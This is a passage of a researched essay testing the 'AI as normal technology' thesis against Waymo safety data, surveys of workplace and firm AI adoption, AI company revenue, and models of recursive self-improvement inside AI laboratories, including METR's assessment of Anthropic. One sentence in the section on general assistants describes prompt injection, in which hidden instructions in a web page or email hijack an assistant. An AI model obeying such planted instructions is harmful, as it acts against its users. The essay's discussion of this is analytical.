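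Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is not part of Waymo, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes that human drivers might never mention to the police, so the two sets of reports can't be compared directly. The researchers read the descriptions of the robotaxi crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

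Waymo's advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rates 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, which the institute attributes to the small number of miles driven there. The article also says that the cars in the study did not use freeways, and that half of their crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The study is good evidence about ordinary crashes on city streets, but much weaker evidence about freeways or deaths.

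### The comparison with teenage drivers

In reply to the essay, Alexander notes that teenagers learn to drive within months while practicing only now and then, and that some can drive tolerably well after 10 to 20 hours. Twenty hours at 30 miles per hour is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 450,000 times as far without a driver, although many of those miles were more for carrying passengers than for training. Alexander therefore thinks the long delay comes mostly from poor data efficiency, meaning that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing. The AI Futures Project expects data efficiency to improve as AI systems get more computing power and better algorithms and help with their own development. It sees no reason for the improvement to stop at the human level.

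A teenager learning to drive already has about sixteen years of experience moving around and guessing what other people will do. This makes the comparison less striking, but it doesn't support the claim that learning to drive takes decades. An AI system might also learn most of what it needs from video or simulation, and then need only a few hours on the road.

Better AI would probably also reduce errors in rare situations. Someone who has never seen a mattress on a freeway still knows to avoid it, and a learner that generalized as well as people do would handle many rare situations the first time. Narayanan and Kapoor's defenders could point out that twenty hours of practice includes very few emergencies, and that new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones.

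It would do much less to shorten the time needed to prove that the cars are safe. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a statistical study which calculated that driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The reason is that deaths are rare. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet had that same rate, r, its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash would be

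P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rn)

A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. So a fleet has to drive about that far without one before anyone can say, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is lower than the human one. One fatal crash along the way raises the distance to about 470 million miles, and neither distance depends on how quickly the software learned.

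It does depend on the size of the fleet. Waymo's 4,000 cars and 50 million miles a quarter work out at about 12,500 miles per car. At that rate, fleets of different sizes would need these times to drive 300 million miles:

| Cars | Miles per quarter | Time to drive 300 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 million | 60 years |
| 1,000 | 12.5 million | 6 years |
| 4,000 | 50 million | 18 months |
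| 20,000 | 250 million | Under 4 months |

A small fleet can't produce proof of safety, and a cautious regulator might not allow a large fleet without it. Major changes to the software can also make old evidence less relevant. Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the vehicles they studied.

However, regulators did not wait for this level of proof. Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers at the end of 2024, when they had driven about 50 million miles, far too few to establish whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Evidence about ordinary crashes comes much sooner. At the rates TechSpot gives, two or three million miles would show that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, and 100 cars could drive that far in about six months. Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网. Human drivers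 would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, so Tesla's record could not yet show much either way.

How long proof takes therefore depends on what evidence people demand. Insurers want more than regulators have required so far. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurance trade group NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members set different rates for automated and human-driven miles.

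Companies also have to get permission to operate in each place. In California, the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles in mid-August 2026. Waymo began opening San Diego to the public about two weeks later, and on October 14 it let anyone there hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). By the end of October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Once the cars and the permit were in place, expansion took weeks. In Germany, where Waymo announced plans in August, it had to start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

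### How much of the delay better AI could remove

Until about 2020, the main obstacle to self-driving cars was that they could not drive well enough. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Defense, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none of them finished. By 2020 Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. The six years since then have gone partly into expanding a working service to 14 cities.

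On this count, about three quarters of the delay came before the cars worked anywhere, and much of that might disappear if AI learned as efficiently as people do. The share due to slow learning could be higher, because Phoenix has wide roads and little bad weather, and Waymo's software still had a lot to learn in 2020. When Newman wrote *Lab vs. Life* in 2025, Waymo still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow. The share could also be lower, because developers spent part of the first sixteen years testing cautiously and waiting for better sensors, and a more efficient learner would still have needed some of that time.

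Suppose a fast takeoff produced an AI system that, after twenty hours of practice, could drive anywhere as well as a careful person. The first sixteen years would shrink to almost nothing, but somebody would still have to build the cars, get permits and persuade passengers. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so a fleet of 20,000 would be about one in 14,000. Even if Waymo kept multiplying its fleet by five every 14 months from there, it would need about five more years to reach a tenth of the country's vehicles. Each robotaxi can do the work of several private cars, which would shorten the wait. Software that ran on cars people already own would also shorten it, though the developer would still need evidence that the software was safe and permission to deploy it.

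Self-driving cars are therefore evidence that large effects on transport would come some years after a working AI system, however fast the research goes. They are much weaker evidence that the system itself must take decades to build. Development was slow partly because the systems learned inefficiently, and a fast takeoff would probably improve learning efficiency first.

Most uses of AI also lack the features that slow down robotaxis. A chatbot needs no vehicle, no depot and usually no permit from a utilities commission. Most of its mistakes put nobody's life at risk, so people can try it on real work and learn from the errors. Waymo's pace since 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how long adoption will take for these uses. However, failures are easier to measure in driving than in much office work, because everyone agrees a crash is a failure and can count crashes per mile. A manager judging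 an AI system's legal or business advice has no comparable measure, and may learn from its mistakes more slowly even though they are less dangerous.

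## Adoption by doctors, programmers and office workers

Chatbots and coding tools face few of the obstacles that slow robotaxis, so their spread through offices is a good test of the normal technology thesis. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, reports that AI models are improving steadily and by some measures at an increasing rate. Adoption should have sped up with them if capabilities set the pace of change, but if people and organizations set it, adoption and its economic effects should have continued at much the same speed.

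### The dispute over how widely people use AI

"AI as Normal Technology" cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of U.S. adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most used it infrequently, so it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, enough to raise labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan put the same figures on a World Bank slide headed "Adoption happens at human speed." The productivity figures are exactly a quarter of the figures for hours, so the calculation appears to assume that AI makes an hour of assisted work 25 percent more productive.

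Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, thinks the essay looks for adoption in the wrong places. A hospital that wants a sepsis prediction tool like Epic's has to hold meetings, pay the vendor, connect the tool to its own systems and train its doctors. But a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without any of this, and the hospital may never know. Alexander, a doctor himself, does this regularly and says a growing number of his colleagues do too. He also cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and 62 percent of programmers used AI to help write code. He takes these as evidence that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted.

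These surveys count everyone who uses AI, however little they use it. The 76 percent figure for doctors also conflicts with one in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Clinical decisions include more than diagnosis, but that alone can hardly explain the gap. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of doctors, so neither reliably represents the whole profession.

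Changes in wording or sampling may also explain part of the jump among lawyers. The U.S. Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services. In November 2025 it began asking whether they used AI in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The programmers' figure comes from a survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and its respondents may be keener on new tools than programmers in general.

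To show that deployment is not diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor report that less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. The weekly share could have been as high as 7 percent, because someone who used such a model once a week would count on only one day in seven. The figure they give also doesn't separate paying users from free ones. Use of these models then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as support for their emphasis on products over models, but it also means that a developer can remove some obstacles to use overnight.

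Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing in their criticism of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. The first users were mostly people who try any app others are talking about, and a year later the total had apparently reached only 200 million. Two months is also too short for workers to reorganize what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that adoption feels faster than it did with the internet, and they no longer dismiss that feeling as a bias. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home. Now everyone can use a new capability as soon as it appears, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it, even if they mostly decide not to.

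Alexander also objects to measuring AI's importance by hours of use. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed retail. His more contentious example is the U.S. tariffs of April 2025, which resembled what several chatbots recommended when people asked them to design a tariff policy. The government denies having used AI to set the tariffs, but if an official did, a single session would have been enough to design them.

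*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate in Asterisk between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, comes closer to the source of the disagreement. Cotra, an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the most conservative adopters determine when AI replaces the last job, while almost anyone could cause the first explosive consequences. The normal technology thesis predicts what will happen across the whole economy, so average use is the right measure for it. But a few bold users could do great harm, or gain a great advantage, while average use stayed low.

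### Workers' use since 2024

The survey behind the essay's own figures provides the most direct test, because the economists who run it, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, have kept repeating it. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that 28.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the third quarter of 2024, and 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which employed adults used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If AI still makes each hour in which it is used 25 percent more productive, using it in 6.3 percent of hours would raise productivity by about 1.6 percent, nearly twice the top of the essay's range.

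Survey respondents also estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the time saved rose from 1.41 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.81 percent two quarters later and 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It grew by 0.40 percentage points in the first six months and by 0.36 in the following year, so time savings have not accelerated along with the models. The latest figure equals about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI.

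The highest answer people can choose on this measure is "more than 4 additional hours," so a person who saves five hours a week gives the same answer as one who saves thirty. If a small group of workers had begun handing most of their work to AI, the series would barely show it.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that working time fell by an average of 3.8 percent among workers who had used generative AI in the past week, or 1.4 percent across the whole workforce. About half of these users saved almost no time, a few saved more than 20 percent, and some took longer than before. The paper attributes the extra time to learning the tools, writing prompts and coordinating with colleagues, the kinds of friction that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

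AI adoption across jobs is "widespread but shallow," according to the Equitable Growth working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but only 40 percent of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. For individual tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it in more than 40 percent of tasks, and at least half do in less than 3 percent.

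The case for fast adoption rests on the first half of that phrase. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. It also estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it. That supports Alexander's point that hours of use understate what AI is worth to people, though this is only a little over half a percent of U.S. economic output.

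### Firms, jobs and productivity

Surveys of firms give very different estimates of AI adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms did, and TechInformed cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that 78 percent of the U.S. labor force works at firms that have adopted AI. An analysis by the Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys from mid-2024, whose estimates of AI use at work also varied widely, from about 5 to 40 percent.

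| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | U.S. businesses | AI use in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% of businesses |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Employed U.S. adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI use for work in the past week | 39.2% of workers |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the U.S., UK, Germany and Australia | Active use of AI by the firm | 69% of firms |
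| Atlanta Fed | U.S. executives | Workers at firms that have adopted AI | 78% of the labor force |

Firm size explains part of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census data, puts adoption at 18 percent of firms, but at 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows the same pattern in August 2026, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI. Much of the rest probably depends on what people count as use. A manager may not know what employees do with a chatbot, or may not think tidying up emails is worth reporting. Executives may also overstate use because they want their firm to look modern.

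The Census survey is the best of these for tracking change over time, although its question changed in November 2025. On the old question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. On the new one, 22 percent of businesses expected around the start of 2026 to be using AI within six months, but the share had not passed 20 percent by early May. Adoption is growing fast from a low base, but not quite as fast as firms predicted. Even among adopters, 57 percent use AI in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

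The effects on jobs are even smaller. Tabarrok compares answers from two rounds of a Census question that asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the past six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6 percent of respondents reported no change. Two years later, after far better models had come out, 95.7 percent did, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

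Sixty-four percent of adopters said they had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, much like the factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts. Fifteen percent had built new workflows, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills.

One Census figure did rise quickly. About a tenth of the firms using AI say it has taken over tasks that employees used to do. Tabarrok reports that the share of this group saying AI had taken over many tasks rose from 2.4 percent in the earlier round to 7.1 percent in the later one, while the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent. Since only about a fifth of firms use AI, those reporting many tasks are about one in 700 of all firms. If substitution kept tripling every two years, it would matter a great deal within a decade, but two observations of a small group are not enough to establish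 a trend.

Surveys of executives differ on whether AI has raised productivity. In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and those who used AI regularly averaged only about an hour and a half a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical U.S. firms, who reported gains, though the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but its effects are not clear in aggregate data.

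U.S. productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They find that AI has had small and mixed effects on the labor market, with some evidence of an impact on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026 and expect most of the transition to come later.

Their paper also describes an effect that did not require people to adopt AI first. Companies building data centers have driven up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and together with higher software prices this has been enough to raise headline inflation. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, but this effect comes largely from building AI and from investors' expectations of demand that may arrive years later.

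Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right about the economy as a whole. Models improved much faster than firms changed, and there was no matching acceleration in hours saved, productivity or employment effects. The averages don't show whether the same is true of the heaviest users.

### Programmers and the growth in spending

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else. In 2025 Alexander cited a claim by Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, that a million daily users were generating almost a billion lines of code a day. He also cited a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. Cursor's figures come to almost a thousand lines per user per day, but lines are a poor measure of useful software because programmers may rewrite or discard many of them.

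In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan said that one reason some uses of AI succeed before others is that their errors do less damage. A research tool that writes a flawed report does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. Software has the same advantage, because a programmer can run the code, see it fail and fix it before any customer is affected. Programmers also need no license to do this. Software development is therefore evidence of how fast AI can spread where mistakes are easy to find and do little damage, and weaker evidence about medicine or law.

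Official surveys are only beginning to show effects on software firms. At least 92 percent of respondents to the Census question reported no change in employment in every sector except information, which includes software publishers. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, notes that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code seem able to automate a huge range of tasks but are too recent to appear in the data.

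AI's effects may already show up in spending. Alexander regards willingness to pay as perhaps the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users, and by that measure adoption has accelerated enormously. Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports, citing a securities filing, that the company's revenue was $17 billion in that quarter, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. The share of work hours saved grew much more slowly, by about a fifth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

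These two facts are compatible if a small number of customers account for most of the new spending. A firm that runs coding agents all day can spend far more on AI than thousands of office workers who use a chatbot to improve their emails, but a survey of employees would count each of its programmers only once. Some of the revenue may also have come from customers who switched from other AI companies, which would not increase AI use overall. Total revenue doesn't show which customers are spending the money or whether the spending pays off, and firms often spend heavily on a new technology before they know whether it will. And $17 billion a quarter, earned worldwide, is equivalent to about 0.2 percent of U.S. economic output, so even very fast growth at one supplier may not show up in national statistics.

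Anthropic's revenue is good evidence against the version of the thesis in which every kind of user adopts AI slowly, but it does not contradict the claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

### Whether missing capabilities explain slow adoption

The evidence so far is also consistent with firms adopting AI slowly because it still can't do most jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that people blame slow diffusion when the real cause is missing capabilities. He expects that an AI system able to do what a human employee does would spread very quickly, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and a firm with one good AI worker could copy it, whereas each new human hire is a gamble.

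The argument is strong because firms already have a quick way to take on new workers. American employers hire several million people every month, most of whom start without knowing how their new workplace operates. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that much of this knowledge is unwritten, but new employees pick it up by asking questions, making small mistakes and remembering the corrections. An AI that could learn the same way would not need a specialized product for each industry.

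Cotra made a similar argument about reliability. She suggested that AI might still be below human level in one or two key abilities, in particular noticing and correcting its own errors and learning from little data. Once AI had those, it might become reliable in many fields at once, without the long effort of fixing one application at a time. Narayanan replied that he considered a long delay most likely but "not logically required."

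An invented example shows how capability could overcome friction without removing it. Suppose an employee costs a firm $80,000 a year, and reorganizing the job around AI costs $20,000. The time needed to recover that cost is

payback time = cost of reorganizing / yearly saving

If AI saves 3.8 percent of the employee's time, the firm gains $3,040 a year and takes more than six and a half years to recover the cost. If AI can do the whole job for $20,000 a year, the firm gains $60,000 a year and recovers the cost in four months. Reorganizing is equally hard in both cases, but a sensible manager might not bother in the first. Slow adoption of today's tools is therefore weak evidence about how firms would treat a much more capable one.

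There is good evidence that friction matters too. Workers in Europe and the United States can use largely the same models, yet Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find large differences in how many do. Worker demographics and the mix of firms explain an important share of the gap. Adoption is also correlated with how firms manage their staff and whether they actively encourage AI use. The task-level survey likewise found large differences among Americans doing very similar work. Missing capabilities alone cannot explain these differences, since the models are largely the same. But such friction should matter most when the benefit is modest, as it is for the half of users who save almost no time, so the findings do not refute Patel.

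Some of the evidence supports either explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI now sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on personalized pesticide recommendations. They see this as the hard work that adoption requires. Patel could answer that a competent new agronomist wouldn't need a team of engineers, and that the engineers make up for what the model can't yet learn by itself.

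Narayanan's main reply to Cotra was that AI has to learn much of its work through real use, which is also his argument about self-driving cars. This reply is about how soon the AI employee will exist. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that things would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Their disagreement with Patel is therefore less about how quickly such an AI would spread than about whether anyone can build it before the slow work of adoption is well under way.

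Legal barriers are a partial exception. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation would still apply to an AI as good as any doctor, even if it paid for itself sooner. But hospitals and patients would then have a much stronger reason to lobby for changing them.

### New firms built around AI

A new firm can organize its work around AI from the start, without having to persuade anyone to give up an old way of working. Some manufacturers did the same with the electric motor, building new factories around it instead of converting old ones. If such firms were much cheaper or better, they could take customers from established companies that had never decided to adopt AI.

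The four-country survey mildly supports this idea, since younger firms used AI more than older ones. The Census data are evidence against it, because the smallest firms, which include many new ones, use AI least. The companies that develop AI are the best example of rapid entry. Carollo and colleagues find that these companies have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But they grew by selling a new product, much of it to existing firms, and did not have to replace hospitals or banks.

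How long replacement would take depends mostly on how fast the new firms grow. If firms built around AI had 0.1 percent of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would reach half the industry's sales in about nine years. If they tripled it every year, they would take less than six. Either would be much faster than factory electrification, but this assumes that customers would trust the newcomers and regulators would license them. In banking and medicine, newcomers face the same rules as established firms and often have less experience with them.

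Narayanan has raised a different objection, that success in business is relative, so an AI that is good at running companies gives nobody an edge once every competitor can use it. Cotra accepted this but thought the result would still be a very different world, in which people remained chief executives in name while competition forced them to let AI make the decisions. Narayanan agreed that "we're definitely headed for that world," gradually, over decades, and compared it to how no company can now compete without the internet. His objection is strongest when competing firms all use the same AI. An established firm that is slow to adopt AI could still lose business to newcomers, and that competition is one of the few forces that could make slow firms adopt quickly.

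### A general assistant that works out of the box

In the debate with Cotra, she also asked Narayanan whether he would think differently about the speed of AI's effects if, in 2025 or 2026, there was a fairly general personal assistant that worked without special setup. It would have to send emails, book flights and work well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan answered that this "would definitely be a big shift." Many people had expected such assistants soon after GPT-4, but he said several obstacles had prevented this, including unreliability, cost, poor understanding of context and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the assistant. He said that if developers overcame all of them within one or two years, even for a single application, it would significantly change his assessment.

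Narayanan accepted an even easier test. Cotra described an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. He said such an agent would be "super convincing," because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

The two years are nearly over, but there is no agreed measure of "well enough that you'd want to use it", so the result depends on whose judgment one accepts. In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still saw reliability as a problem. A paper they co-wrote proposes that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). Agents have improved a great deal since then, particularly at long software tasks, but success at those tasks doesn't show that people can trust an agent with their inbox and credit card.

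There is also little sign, at least up to early 2026, that people widely used a general AI assistant at work. In the Census supplement that ended in February, 85 percent of the firms using generative AI named writing or editing documents and email among its biggest uses, about half named searching for information, and 45 percent named summarizing documents. In all of these uses, an employee usually reads the result before anything happens, whereas an assistant that books flights has to act on its own. Narayanan does not seem to have made the shift he described, since in November 2026 he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani still expected human and organizational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities do.

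## AI research inside the laboratories

An AI company is usually the first user of its own models. Its researchers can use a new model to write code, run experiments and analyze results on the day it is ready. They need no vendor contract or license, and they already understand the product. Managers can rearrange the work around it without asking a regulator, and a failed experiment wastes money and computing time but doesn't injure anyone. Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, names the laboratories, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most. He says concerns about diffusion "lose most of their force" inside the laboratories.

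AI research matters more to the normal technology thesis than any other case, because a fast takeoff would start there. Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement or early strong AGI would count against their view. Slow adoption in hospitals and offices cannot prevent either one if the research happens inside a few companies that adopt AI immediately. Only limits on the research itself could prevent them, such as a shortage of good ideas or computing power.

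### Herding and gradual automation

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that herding continues today, since the transformer has dominated the field for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. They leave open whether AI-run research could break this pattern, and allow that RSI might speed up methods without limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the field is nowhere close to RSI, faces many more unsolved research problems than they had realized, and may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

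Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to be gradual because AI development already relies heavily on AI. Alexander, who also expects it to be gradual, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one next to it, but nobody would want to ski down. A simple formula supports the comparison. If AI does a share *a* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

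maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

If AI's share of the work rises from 10 to 20 percent, the maximum speedup rises from 1.1 times to 1.25, but a rise from 80 to 90 percent doubles it from 5 times to 10. Steady automation could therefore have little effect for years and then speed up research sharply. The formula is also useful to Narayanan, who thinks people will keep doing the hard-to-specify work between the tasks that AI takes over. If that work made up a tenth of the total, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good the models became.

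AI's effect on herding, the tendency of researchers to concentrate on the same ideas, is harder to assess. AI labor is cheap, so a company could use it to test unfashionable ideas that no researcher would risk a career on. But thousands of copies of one model may reason in similar ways, and could then herd even more than people do.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Forecasters often express this as r, the number of times software's efficiency doubles when researchers double the total effort they have ever put into improving it. Software is more efficient when it achieves the same results with less computing power. Doubling the total effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient if r is 1.2, but only about 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7. Herding would lower r because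 extra effort would go into ideas that others had already explored.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they put in twice as much effort each month. But each doubling of efficiency also requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Dividing the growth in required effort by the growth in monthly effort gives

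time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 53 years |

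Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 1.2, doubling times shorten so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model cannot predict when.

The starting pace matters too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, estimates that algorithmic efficiency has been rising about sixfold a year. Starting at that pace, a thousandfold gain would take about two and a half years at r = 1.2 and about 21 years at r = 0.7. But companies were also adding researchers and chips during the years the estimate covers, so a loop that ran on software alone might start more slowly.

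There is no settled estimate of r, because outsiders cannot see how much effort companies put into research, and effort and efficiency have risen together for years. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought considers how this year's evidence bears on each part of the loop. He now thinks better models add much more research labor than he had believed, but he is only slightly more optimistic about r, which measures how much a given amount of research effort improves the models. He gives no figure for r and concludes that runaway acceleration "could go either way." Even without it, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

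### Scarce computing power

In the model, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers might multiply research output by only 2^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 and α = 0.5, successive doublings take 12, 15.1 and 19 months, so progress slows down when it would otherwise have accelerated. With the same α, progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. More efficient software eases this limit because many experiments then need fewer chips, but it doesn't help with experiments that researchers have to run at full scale.

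Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie progress even more closely to chips. In their model, investment in computing power also leads to better algorithms, and AI cannot enter a runaway loop by improving software alone. The historical data fit this model but don't confirm it, because computing power and AI capabilities have both grown steadily since 2019, which makes it hard to tell how much capabilities depend on computing power.

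This year provided a better test, because AI labor inside the laboratories suddenly increased while the growth of computing power did not accelerate. If chips were a strict bottleneck, the extra labor would have made little difference. Davidson notes that progress roughly doubled in speed, and thinks this rules out the strong bottleneck views some economists hold. But he still considers it plausible that chips will become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would need larger training runs to discover or use them.

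The same chips can also do more AI work each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That implies about 1.8 times as much agent capacity per unit of computing power.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than public estimates typically assumed. This is evidence against attributing recent progress to larger training runs, which AI programmers cannot speed up much. Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers find better algorithms by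 running many experiments, which use a lot of computing power even when the final training run is modest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a laboratory is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

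The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

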